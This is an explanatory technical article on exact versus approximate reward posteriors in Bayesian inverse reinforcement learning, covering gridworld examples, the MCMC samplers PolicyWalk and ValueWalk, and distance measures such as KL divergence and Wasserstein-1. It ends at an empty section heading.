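# Approximate versus exact posteriors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

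## What is a posterior over rewards, and why is it approximated?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an expert is pursuing some reward and tries to infer that reward from the expert's behaviour, either to understand the expert or to build a machine that can do the same job. Many methods return a single reward function. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior, which gives more weight to those that are plausible to begin with and explain the behaviour well. Outside small problems, nobody can compute this posterior or sample from it accurately, so researchers use approximations that take less computation. An agent that relies on an approximation may act differently from one that uses the exact posterior.

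### A world of nine tiles

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of sets of states and actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

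*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-by-three gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner is worth 10 and ends the episode, and the square between the two corners is a hazard worth −30. A competent agent goes around the hazard by moving down, right, right and up.

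Some arithmetic makes this concrete. Let the other seven tiles be worth nothing, let every move succeed, let a bump into the wall leave the agent where it was, and set $\gamma$ to 0.9 (choices made for the calculation, not taken from the paper). The optimal Q-value is the expected return from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

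From the starting corner, a step down puts the goal three moves away, so its Q-value is $0.9^4 \times 10$, or about 6.56. A step right onto the hazard has a Q-value of −18.9. Bumping into the wall wastes one move, so its Q-value is 5.90.

### From demonstrations to a posterior

The observer knows the grid and the rules of movement but not the rewards. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed treating the expert's actions as evidence about the rewards. The calculation starts from a prior $p(R)$, the observer's beliefs before any demonstration. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior peaked at zero for problems where most states probably have negligible reward. For planning problems with a few valuable goals, they prefer a Beta prior, which concentrates probability at the low and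 high ends of the reward range.

The observer also needs a model of how the expert behaves, given a reward. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times the optimal Q-value. For a set of demonstrations $D$, made up of state-action pairs, the likelihood is

$$p(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

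where $Q^*$ belongs to the candidate reward $R$. Ramachandran and Amir wrote $\alpha$ for $\beta$ and abbreviated the denominator to a constant; the fuller form is the one that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use. The product assumes that the expert's policy stays the same over time, so that each action counts as a separate piece of evidence.

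The coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert chooses the best action. The expert acts at random when $\beta$ is 0 and chooses the best action more often as $\beta$ grows. In the nine-tile world, an expert in the starting corner steps down with probability 0.49 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.93 when it is 5. Nearly all of the remaining probability is on bumping harmlessly into the wall, because the hazard is much worse.

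Bayes' rule then combines the two:

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\, p(R)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, which is an integral with one dimension for each unknown reward. The integral has nine dimensions for this grid and 64 for an eight-by-eight grid.

### Why the posterior stays wide

Enough flips will pin down the bias of a coin. Enough demonstrations will not, in general, pin down a reward.

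The rewards above, $R_1$, are 10 at the goal, −30 on the hazard and 0 elsewhere. A second reward function, $R_2$, gives −2 at the goal, −31.2 on the hazard and −1.2 elsewhere. Every reward under $R_2$ is negative, and the agent heads for the goal to exit because staying longer is worse. Yet every optimal Q-value under $R_2$ is exactly 12 lower than under $R_1$, and a constant shift cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. Both reward functions therefore give the same action probabilities in every state, whatever the value of $\beta$.

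Only the prior can separate them, and it may favour the wrong one. Bajgar and colleagues gave each tile's reward in their own grid an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Under that prior, the posterior density is about 6% higher at $R_2$ than at $R_1$, however many demonstrations an $R_1$ expert provides. The posterior they sampled has the same ambiguity. The goal tile's reward could be positive or mildly negative, and it was negative only when other tiles' rewards were negative too.

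$R_1$ and $R_2$ differ by potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Here $\Phi$ is 12 on every tile and zero once the episode is over. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* showed that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains with a Boltzmann-rational expert and unlimited data. The policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected value. When rewards depend only on the state, as they do in this grid, the further change no longer applies and many forms of shaping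 are ruled out, but the reward is still not unique, as $R_1$ and $R_2$ show.

Stuart Russell's 1998 paper on inverse reinforcement learning already observed that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000, treats this as a key issue. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The Boltzmann model handles this case because it predicts that an expert with nothing to gain would act at random, and a purposeful expert does not. Ramachandran and Amir motivated their distribution with a less extreme four-state example, in which the expert keeps returning to a state whose best action leads at random to one of three states, any of which could hold the reward.

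Demonstrations also cover few states. In the main gridworld tests of the 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner five demonstrations of five steps each in a world of 64 states, so the expert visited at most 25 of them. The learner has only indirect evidence about the rest, namely that the expert did not head there. Skalse and colleagues show that if the expert is perfectly optimal, rewards in unvisited states can take almost any value, as long as they do not make a detour worthwhile. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, more data resolves this ambiguity, because the expert eventually tries every action and so reaches every reachable state, but it does not resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. A wide posterior is therefore often correct, and a narrow approximation to it may look more informative while being wrong.

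### The planning bottleneck

The integral in Bayes' rule has a closed-form solution only in a few special cases. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms whose samples converge to a target distribution, avoids computing the integral. It needs only the ratio of the posterior at two candidate rewards, and the integral cancels in that ratio.

The likelihood is harder to avoid computing. Evaluating it for one candidate reward requires the optimal Q-values for that reward, which means solving the planning problem from the beginning or close to it. The equation for $Q^*$ has $Q^*$ on both sides and includes a maximum, so a solver has to iterate until the values settle. Changing the reward of a single tile can change the whole table of Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues note that a sampler of the original kind may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times.

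They also timed Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm. Successive MCMC samples resemble one another, so they measured the time per effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw. This was 0.86 seconds on a grid of nine tiles, 9 seconds on 36 and 246 seconds on 144. With 16 times as many tiles, each effective sample took nearly 290 times as long. A thousand of them on the largest grid would take almost three days.

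These are toy grids with known rules. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single solve can easily take hours when planning requires training a deep neural network. A thousand solves of three hours each would take about four months. ValueWalk, a sampler from Bajgar and colleagues (2024), avoids the repeated planning by proposing Q-values and deriving rewards from them, but it still took 2 to 19 hours on three simple control tasks. AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's approximate method, took one to five minutes.

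### The substitutes and their uses

AVRIL and QVIRL, the method of the 2026 paper, both use variational inference. This approximates the posterior with the distribution closest to it, by a chosen measure, from a fixed family, usually Gaussians.

An ensemble trains several reward models and treats each as one hypothesis. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does this for models that score steps of reasoning, replacing an intractable integral over reward hypotheses with a weighted sum over the ensemble's members. Dropout produces a similar spread of predictions from one neural network by switching off random units each time. A Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian to the curvature there. Brown and Niekum, whose work Chan and van der Schaar discuss, changed the likelihood instead of approximating the posterior's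 shape. Their likelihood uses people's preferences between pairs of demonstrations, which takes much less computation but requires somebody to supply the preferences.

How accurate an approximate posterior must be depends on its use. The most common use is choosing a policy for the learner, or apprentice, to follow. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. This holds because the return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward. An approximation with the right mean is therefore enough for this purpose, even if its spread is badly wrong.

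When an apprentice avoids risk, its choices depend on the posterior's spread as well as its mean. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid in which the apprentice knows, almost exactly, the reward of every tile but one. For the unknown tile, the prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10, and the single demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or avoiding it. From the bottom right corner, the apprentice can reach the goal by crossing this tile or by taking a detour. Under the mean rewards, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When the apprentice instead values each reward at its mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut falls to 2.7 and the apprentice takes the detour. By linear interpolation, a posterior with the same mean and half the spread would put the shortcut at about 5.35, so the apprentice would take the shortcut.

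A posterior can also guide which demonstration to request from the expert next. In active learning, the learner picks the starting state that it expects will most reduce its uncertainty or most improve its policy. If an approximation understates the uncertainty about the reward in some states, the learner has little reason to request demonstrations there, and the mistake can persist.

### Approximation error and model error

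A learner can infer the wrong reward even from the exact posterior, because that posterior depends on a prior and a model of the expert, and either may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely right outside very narrow domains. For instance, most work in the field assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural research contradicts both assumptions.

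Approximation error is the gap between an approximate posterior and the exact one. Model error is the gap between the exact posterior and the truth that comes from a wrong prior or a wrong model of the expert. Posterior width caused by scarce or ambiguous data is neither kind of error. Comparing an approximation with the exact posterior isolates approximation error, whereas comparing it with the true reward mixes the two errors, which can even offset each other and leave a poor approximation of a bad posterior close to the true reward. So much of the evidence comes from gridworlds because the exact posterior can be sampled properly only in small problems. With the prior and the expert model held fixed, how far are approximate posteriors from the exact one, and when is the distance large enough to change what an agent does?

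## How is an exact reward posterior obtained in a small problem?

In a small problem, an MCMC sampler can run long enough for its samples to stand in for the exact posterior. They would match it exactly only in the limit of an infinite run, so any finite run leaves some error. Two samplers are used most often for reward posteriors. PolicyWalk, the original algorithm of Ramachandran and Amir, samples reward functions and solves for the Q-values of each one. ValueWalk samples values and derives the rewards from them.

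### PolicyWalk: from rewards to Q-values

PolicyWalk works on a lattice with spacing $\delta$, in which every point is a complete reward function. It starts at a random point $R$ and finds the optimal policy by policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. Then it repeats three steps:

1. Propose a neighbouring point $\tilde R$, in which one state's reward is higher or lower by $\delta$.
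2. Compute the Q-values for $\tilde R$ under the old policy. For a fixed policy these are a linear function of the rewards, so this step costs little. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, the optimal policy has changed, and policy iteration runs again from the old policy.
3. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min\{1,\; p(\tilde R \mid D)/p(R \mid D)\}$. Otherwise stay at $R$, which counts as a sample once more.

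The nine-tile world of the previous section can serve as an example, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each tile's reward and $\delta$ set to 1. The chain is at the true rewards and proposes raising the hazard's reward from −30 to −29. The optimal policy stays the same, the demonstrations are about as probable as before, and the prior density rises by 34%, so the chain moves. It would accept the reverse move with probability 0.74. These acceptance probabilities make the flow of probability from any point to its neighbour equal the flow back. This property, called detailed balance, keeps the posterior unchanged once the chain has reached it.

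Restarting from the old policy saves work, but the algorithm still has to plan whenever the optimal policy changes. Other samplers over rewards have the same problem. The algorithm in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) draws an entirely new reward function from the prior at each step, along with a new rationality coefficient, and has to compute the matching softmax policy. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still gives inner planning as the reason MCMC over rewards takes so much computation.

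Small steps also slow exploration of the posterior. On nine tiles with $\delta = 1$, a random walk needs about 900 accepted steps before a given tile's reward has typically moved by 10, one prior standard deviation. A million steps therefore contain only about 1,100 moves of that size.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly under a uniform prior. With $N$ states and rewards no larger than order $1/N$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps. However, the proof ignores the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which varies with the reward. The bound also contains the factor $\exp(4\alpha N R_{\max}/(1-\gamma))$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest allowed reward, and this factor stays constant only because $R_{\max}$ shrinks as $N$ grows. Ramachandran and Amir argue that one can rescale the rewards without changing the optimal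 policy. But rescaling preserves the posterior only if $\alpha$ grows in proportion, which leaves the exponent as large as before. With nine tiles, $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 30$, the exponent is 10,800. Users therefore can't rely on the theorem to decide how long to run the sampler and have to check for convergence afterwards.

### ValueWalk: from Q-values to rewards

Rearranging the equation for the optimal Q-value gives the inverse Bellman equation:

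$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here the Q-values are given and the reward is unknown, so one pass of subtraction recovers the reward. Computing Q-values from a reward requires iteration. Value iteration, the simplest method, sweeps repeatedly over all states, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, guaranteeing a 100,000-fold reduction in that error takes 110 sweeps. Bajgar and colleagues note that reward functions and tables of optimal Q-values correspond one to one, so a search over Q-values excludes no reward.

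Gridworlds usually attach rewards to states alone, and then the two spaces differ in size. A grid of 64 tiles with five actions has 320 Q-values but only 64 rewards. The sampler should then work with state values, where $V(s)$ is the highest Q-value in state $s$:

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

In the nine-tile world, the centre tile has a value of 8.1. Suppose the sampler proposes 9.1 and leaves the other values unchanged. The formula then gives the centre a reward of 1 instead of 0, and gives the tiles to its left and below it rewards of −0.9. The other six rewards stay the same.

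ValueWalk scores a proposal by evaluating the prior at the derived rewards and the likelihood at the proposed values. It also needs a correction, because a probability density measures probability per unit of volume, and the map from values to rewards changes volumes. In the Q-value version, Bajgar and colleagues write the prior density as

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma \bar P)\,Q\big)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

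where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar P$ holds the probabilities of passing from one state-action pair to the next when the agent always takes the best action. The determinant is always positive, and the sampler has to recompute it only when the optimal policy changes.

For example, if the best plan is to stay on one tile forever, a reward of $r$ gives a value of $r/(1-\gamma)$, or $10r$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9. One unit of reward is spread over ten units of value, so the density per unit of value is a tenth as high, and the determinant is 0.1. If there are no random slips and the best plan leads from every tile to the exit without looping, the determinant is 1.

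Because the whole calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method gives the current point a random push and simulates its motion as a frictionless ball on a surface whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior density. The gradient steers the ball, so it can travel far and still end in a region of high probability. An accept-or-reject step corrects the simulation's numerical error. ValueWalk uses the no-U-turn variant, which ends each simulation when the path starts to double back.

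Bajgar and colleagues proved that if the chain over Q-values satisfies detailed balance for the Q-value posterior, the chain of derived rewards satisfies it for the reward posterior. If the chain can also reach every region and runs long enough, the rewards are samples from the reward posterior, though the proof does not establish how long the chain must run.

### The 2024 validation

Bajgar and colleagues compared the samplers on their three-by-three grid, using the same 50 demonstration steps and the same normal prior with standard deviation 10 on each tile's reward. ValueWalk produced 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps. PolicyWalk produced 1 million, because its successive samples are much more alike. A third sampler, PolicyWalk-HMC, produced 1,000 samples. It kept PolicyWalk's planning step but proposed rewards by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so including it separates the benefit of better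 proposals from the benefit of avoiding planning.

They used two diagnostics on the chains. R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992, compares several chains. If each chain has $n$ samples, $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B/n$ is the variance of the chains' means, then

$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{n-1}{n}W + \frac{B}{n}}{W}}$$

R-hat is near 1 when all the chains have settled into the same distribution, and larger when they are stuck in different places and their means are widely spread. It was at most 1.01 for every tile in the two Hamiltonian samplers. By the formula with $n = 1{,}000$, the chain means may still scatter by up to about 15% of the posterior's standard deviation. Bajgar and colleagues do not say how many chains they ran, and software can also compute R-hat from a single chain by splitting it and comparing the halves.

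Effective sample size corrects for the similarity of successive samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, 1,000 samples are worth about 53 independent ones. The error in an estimated mean is the posterior's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, so 1,000 effective samples locate the mean to within about 3% of a standard deviation. The tails are harder to pin down, since only about 50 of those samples fall in the lowest 5%.

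The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce one as large. Its p-values for PolicyWalk against ValueWalk were above 0.2 for all nine tiles. With 1,000 independent samples on one side and far more on the other, such a p-value means that the largest gap was below about 3.4 percentage points. By comparison, halving the standard deviation of a normal distribution produces a gap of 16 points. The two samplers therefore agree closely on each tile's reward taken alone.

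They differ greatly in speed. Bajgar and colleagues also ran all three on larger versions of the grid and measured the seconds per effective sample:

| Sampler | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | 144 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

Hamiltonian proposals alone hardly speed up PolicyWalk on nine tiles, but they make it 13 times faster on 144 tiles. ValueWalk, which also works with values instead of rewards, is another 24 times faster on the larger problem. It would take about 13 minutes to produce a thousand effective samples, compared with almost three days for PolicyWalk. Later gridworld studies could therefore compute a reference posterior for every world they tested.

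### The shape of the posterior

Bajgar and colleagues found that the posterior tended to concentrate around the true rewards, except at the goal, where it left the sign of the reward uncertain. The hazard's reward was strongly skewed, some pairs of rewards were very tightly correlated, and some joint distributions had sharp edges, so the posterior was far from a set of independent normal distributions. In nearly all of the posterior probability, the hazard had a lower reward than either of the two tiles below it. AVRIL, which fits an independent normal distribution to each tile's reward, gave much narrower distributions for some tiles.

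The nine-tile calculation explains the skew. If the other rewards are at their true values, crossing the hazard and taking the detour are equally good when the hazard's reward is about −1.7. A much higher reward would attract the expert to the hazard, so the likelihood falls steeply above that value. At −10 or −20 the expert avoids the hazard almost every time, so the likelihood is nearly the same at both values, and only the prior limits the distribution's long tail of low rewards.

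The sharp edges arise in a similar way. For any two routes, the rewards that make both equally attractive satisfy a linear equation, because each route's return is a weighted sum of the rewards along it. The posterior is high on one side of the boundary defined by this equation and low on the other, and the edge is sharper when the expert is more reliable.

The correlations at the goal follow from the constant shift in values that separates $R_1$ from $R_2$ in the previous section. Every intermediate shift predicts the same behaviour, so the corresponding rewards form one continuous ridge. The sampler can move along this ridge between positive and negative rewards at the goal without crossing a region of low probability.

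Bajgar and colleagues (2026) ran ValueWalk on another three-by-three grid, with a goal worth 100, occasional random slips and five demonstrations. The state values had roughly normal distributions, while many of the rewards had a negative skew. The inverse Bellman equation can explain this skew, because it subtracts the largest of several uncertain values. The largest of several normal variables usually has a longer upper tail, which becomes a longer lower tail when subtracted. The posterior was also wide, with a standard deviation between 40 and 64 in at least five of the nine tiles, compared with 66 for the prior.

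### How exact is the reference?

Each of the nine Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests covered a single tile, so they could not detect an error in how rewards vary together. Such an error matters because an agent's return is a weighted sum of rewards. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their sum is 1.95 when their correlation is 0.9 and 0.45 when it is −0.9, even though each reward's own distribution is the same in both cases. Bajgar and colleagues plotted the joint distribution for every pair of tiles but did not report a statistical comparison of the joint distributions from the two samplers. A simple way to compare them would be to test the returns of a few fixed routes.

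A chain can also miss a separate region of high probability, called a mode. Between two normal peaks of equal height that are ten standard deviations apart, the density at the midpoint is about seven millionths of its value at either peak, so a sampler that moves through nearby points will almost never cross. R-hat does not detect the missed mode if every chain starts near the same peak, and the effective sample size can still be high because each chain explores its own peak thoroughly. Ramachandran and Amir described reward posteriors as "typically multimodal". The 2024 validation used a normal prior, whose single peak makes multiple modes less likely than the Beta prior they recommend for planning problems. The Beta prior has a peak at both ends of each tile's range, which gives as many as 512 peaks on nine tiles before any data arrive.

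PolicyWalk takes small random steps among rewards, while ValueWalk follows long guided paths among values, so their agreement is some evidence that neither missed a large mode. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests could still fail to detect a missed mode holding 2% or 3% of the probability.

ValueWalk also contains an approximation. The maximum in the inverse Bellman equation has a kink wherever two actions tie, so Bajgar and colleagues replaced it with a softmax-weighted average of the Q-values, whose sharpness is set by a coefficient $\bar\alpha$. With two actions, this average is at most $0.28/\bar\alpha$ below the true maximum. They give no value for $\bar\alpha$, but if it were 10, the error would be below 0.03, which is negligible against a prior standard deviation of 10. The softmax also makes the determinant slightly wrong, because its weights change with the Q-values, which adds a term to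 the derivative that $I - \gamma\bar P$ leaves out. That term shrinks as $\bar\alpha$ grows, except close to ties.

Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to the samples in practice. This is plausible for a world like theirs. The expert keeps heading for the exit, so most of the plausible reward functions have optimal policies without loops, and their determinants are close to 1. Such determinants nearly cancel when the sampler compares two candidates. PolicyWalk needs neither the determinant nor the softened maximum, and its agreement with ValueWalk suggests that neither distorts the individual rewards much on this grid.

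The finding may not carry over to other worlds. Bajgar and colleagues note that in the 2026 paper's random eight-by-eight grids, the best policy sometimes avoids the terminal goals and stays forever on another tile with a positive reward. If moves never fail and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each tile where staying is best multiplies the determinant by 0.1. A sampler that dropped the determinant would therefore give a reward function with two such tiles ten times too much weight relative to a reward function with one. Random slips make this error smaller but do not remove it.

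Knowing which sampler was used doesn't establish that its samples are accurate enough either. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) ran ValueWalk on grids of 64 and 100 tiles. They used 100 warm-up steps, followed by 500 samples on the smaller grid and 1,000 on the larger, kept every other sample, and reported no R-hat. Speed mattered because they restarted the sampler after each new demonstration, and a run on the larger grid took about five minutes. But 500 retained samples are few for estimating the covariance matrix of 100 rewards, which has 5,050 distinct entries. Runs like these may be long enough for choosing the next demonstration but too short for measuring a small approximation error.

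### Checking the sampler without a Markov chain

With one or two unknown rewards, a researcher can integrate numerically instead of using MCMC. For one unknown reward, the researcher chooses closely spaced values across its plausible range, solves the planning problem at each value, and multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the posterior. A thousand values require a thousand solves, which is easy in a small gridworld. Repeating the calculation with half the spacing shows whether the posterior has stopped changing.

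Because this method covers the whole range, it finds every mode wider than the spacing, and it needs neither a determinant nor a softened maximum. With two unknowns it also gives the full joint distribution, which the nine separate tests do not check. The number of solves limits the method to very few unknowns. Two rewards at 201 values each require 40,401 solves, while nine rewards at only 20 values each would require 512 billion.

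Two published problems are small enough for numerical integration. In the 2026 paper's small grid, an apprentice chooses between a shortcut and a detour, and only one tile has a substantially uncertain reward. Bajgar and colleagues checked their approximation there against ValueWalk, but integration would have given an independent answer. The 2025 study used PolicyWalk to sample the rewards in a world with three unknown rewards, each between −100 and 0. Integrating over them in steps of one unit would take about 1.03 million solves, or 17 minutes at one millisecond each.

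In an early check, Ramachandran and Amir compared PolicyWalk's samples in a 16-state world with generated reward functions that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. Keeping only these matching rewards gives independent draws from the exact posterior if the rewards come from the prior and the simulated expert follows the assumed likelihood. But their experts were a Q-learning agent stopped before it converged and a planner with a limited horizon, and neither is Boltzmann-rational, which the likelihood assumes. They also compared the two sets of rewards only by eye, using scatter plots for two states. For larger grids, simulation-based calibration tests a sampler on many rewards drawn from the prior.

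## How is the gap between two reward posteriors measured?

A reference posterior is usually a few thousand sampled reward functions, while an approximate posterior is often a formula, such as a Gaussian with a particular mean and covariance. Comparing the two measures only approximation error. It does not test whether the approximation's credible intervals contain the true reward as often as they should, which they can do even if the approximation does not resemble the exact posterior.

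Bajgar and colleagues argued in 2024 that samples from the true posterior are valuable partly because they show how faster methods deviate from it. In 2026, they tested approximations on 100 random grids, comparing them with the reference posterior by Wasserstein-1 distance and by predicted actions. They also measured coverage, the log density of the true reward, and the returns of the resulting policies. Below, $p$ is the exact posterior and $q$ is the approximation.

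### KL divergence

Variational inference usually minimises the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \int q(R)\, \log \frac{q(R)}{p(R)}\, dR$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It averages over $q$, so it is large when $q$ puts probability where $p$ has almost none. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$, averages over $p$ and is large when $q$ has almost no probability in a region where $p$ has some.

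The two directions of the KL divergence can differ greatly. If the exact posterior $p$ and the approximation $q$ are both normal with the same mean, and $q$ has a tenth of the standard deviation of $p$, then $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ is 1.8 and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ is 47. If $p$ has two equal peaks ten standard deviations apart and $q$ covers only one of them, the values are 0.7 and 24, in the same order.

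A small $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ does not guarantee an accurate mean or spread, as *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) shows with examples. Suppose the exact posterior for one tile's reward has 99% of its probability in a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% in an equally narrow peak at −100. An approximation consisting of only the main peak has a $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ of only 0.01, yet the true standard deviation is ten times as large as the approximate one. An apprentice that relied on this approximation to guard against bad outcomes would miss the 1% chance that the reward is near −100.

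KL is also awkward to estimate, because its formula uses densities and MCMC produces samples. The problem is partly avoidable, since the prior times the likelihood gives the exact posterior density up to the unknown constant $p(D)$. Averaging $\log q(R) - \log\,[p(D \mid R)\,p(R)]$ over draws from $q$ estimates $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ minus $\log p(D)$. Researchers can use this average to rank approximations, because $\log p(D)$ is the same for all of them, but it does not show how far the best approximation's KL is from zero. Similarly, averaging $\log q$ over the reference samples ranks approximations by $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$.

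Researchers often estimate the value itself with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every sample and adds the bumps up. This works well for one unknown at a time. For instance, *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026) evaluates each parameter's density on a uniform grid and reports KL divergence and a version that averages both directions.

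Kernel density estimation fails for a whole reward function. On an eight-by-eight grid, the reward has 64 dimensions, and two independent draws from a 64-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically about 11 standard deviations apart, so the kernels centered on different samples barely overlap. For a smooth density in $d$ dimensions, the squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. Using a thousand times as many samples reduces the error about 250-fold in one dimension, but only by a third in 64.

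### Wasserstein-1 distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$, is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For a single tile's reward, it equals the area between the two cumulative distributions:

$$W_1(p,q) = \int \lvert F_p(r) - F_q(r) \rvert \, dr$$

Given the same number of samples from each posterior, a researcher sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between values of the same rank. The result is in units of reward. The calculation does not require the posteriors' densities, an advantage that *Integration of Active Learning and MCMC Sampling for Efficient Bayesian Calibration* (2024) stresses.

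$W_1$ is never smaller than the error in the mean. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) proves that Wasserstein distances also bound errors in the standard deviation, the covariance and the credible intervals. The bounds on spread use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares distances before averaging them and then takes the square root. In the example with 1% of the probability at −100, $W_1$ is 1, the same as the error in the mean, and the Wasserstein-2 distance is about 9.7.

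However, $W_1$ combines errors of location and spread in one number. A normal approximation with the right mean but half the right standard deviation is at a $W_1$ distance of 0.4 standard deviations from the exact posterior, and so is one with the right spread whose mean is off by 0.4 standard deviations. Only the error in the mean can change which policy has the highest expected return.

Sampling noise also adds to the distance. Two sets of 5,000 independent draws from the same normal distribution are about 0.03 standard deviations apart on average, and two sets of 500 about 0.08. Bajgar and colleagues list ValueWalk's distance from itself as zero, which is true by definition, but the distance between two separate runs would show how small a gap the reference could detect. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) calls distance to MCMC samples only a crude proxy for a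 posterior's quality, because MCMC's guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely long runs.

### Errors in how rewards vary together

Comparing the posteriors one tile at a time ignores correlations. In the earlier example, two tiles' rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.45. An approximation that gets both individual distributions right but treats them as independent gives the sum a standard deviation of 1.41. $W_1$ is still zero for each tile, and each tile's intervals have the right coverage. The joint KL divergence reflects the error, with $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ at 3.4 and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ at 0.83.

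Computing $W_1$ on whole reward functions would also capture correlations, but sampling noise dominates the estimate in high dimensions. For example, if two sets of 5,000 draws come from the same 64-dimensional standard normal distribution, the nearest neighbour of a typical draw in the other set is about 8 standard deviations away. The estimated $W_1$ would therefore be at least that large even if the two posteriors were identical.

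A practical alternative is joint coverage, which *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) uses to compare approximate posteriors with an exact baseline. It fits an ellipsoid to samples from one distribution, using their mean and covariance, and counts how many samples from the other fall inside. The count is worth making in both directions. In the two-tile example, the approximation's 90% ellipse contains 88% of the exact posterior, close to the nominal 90%, but the exact posterior's 90% ellipse contains only 47% of the approximation. The method suits roughly elliptical posteriors, unlike the skewed, sharp-edged one from the 2024 grid. Comparing the returns of fixed routes avoids assuming an elliptical shape and reduces the problem to one dimension, though it tests only the combinations of rewards that those routes collect.

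### Coverage and the log density of the true reward

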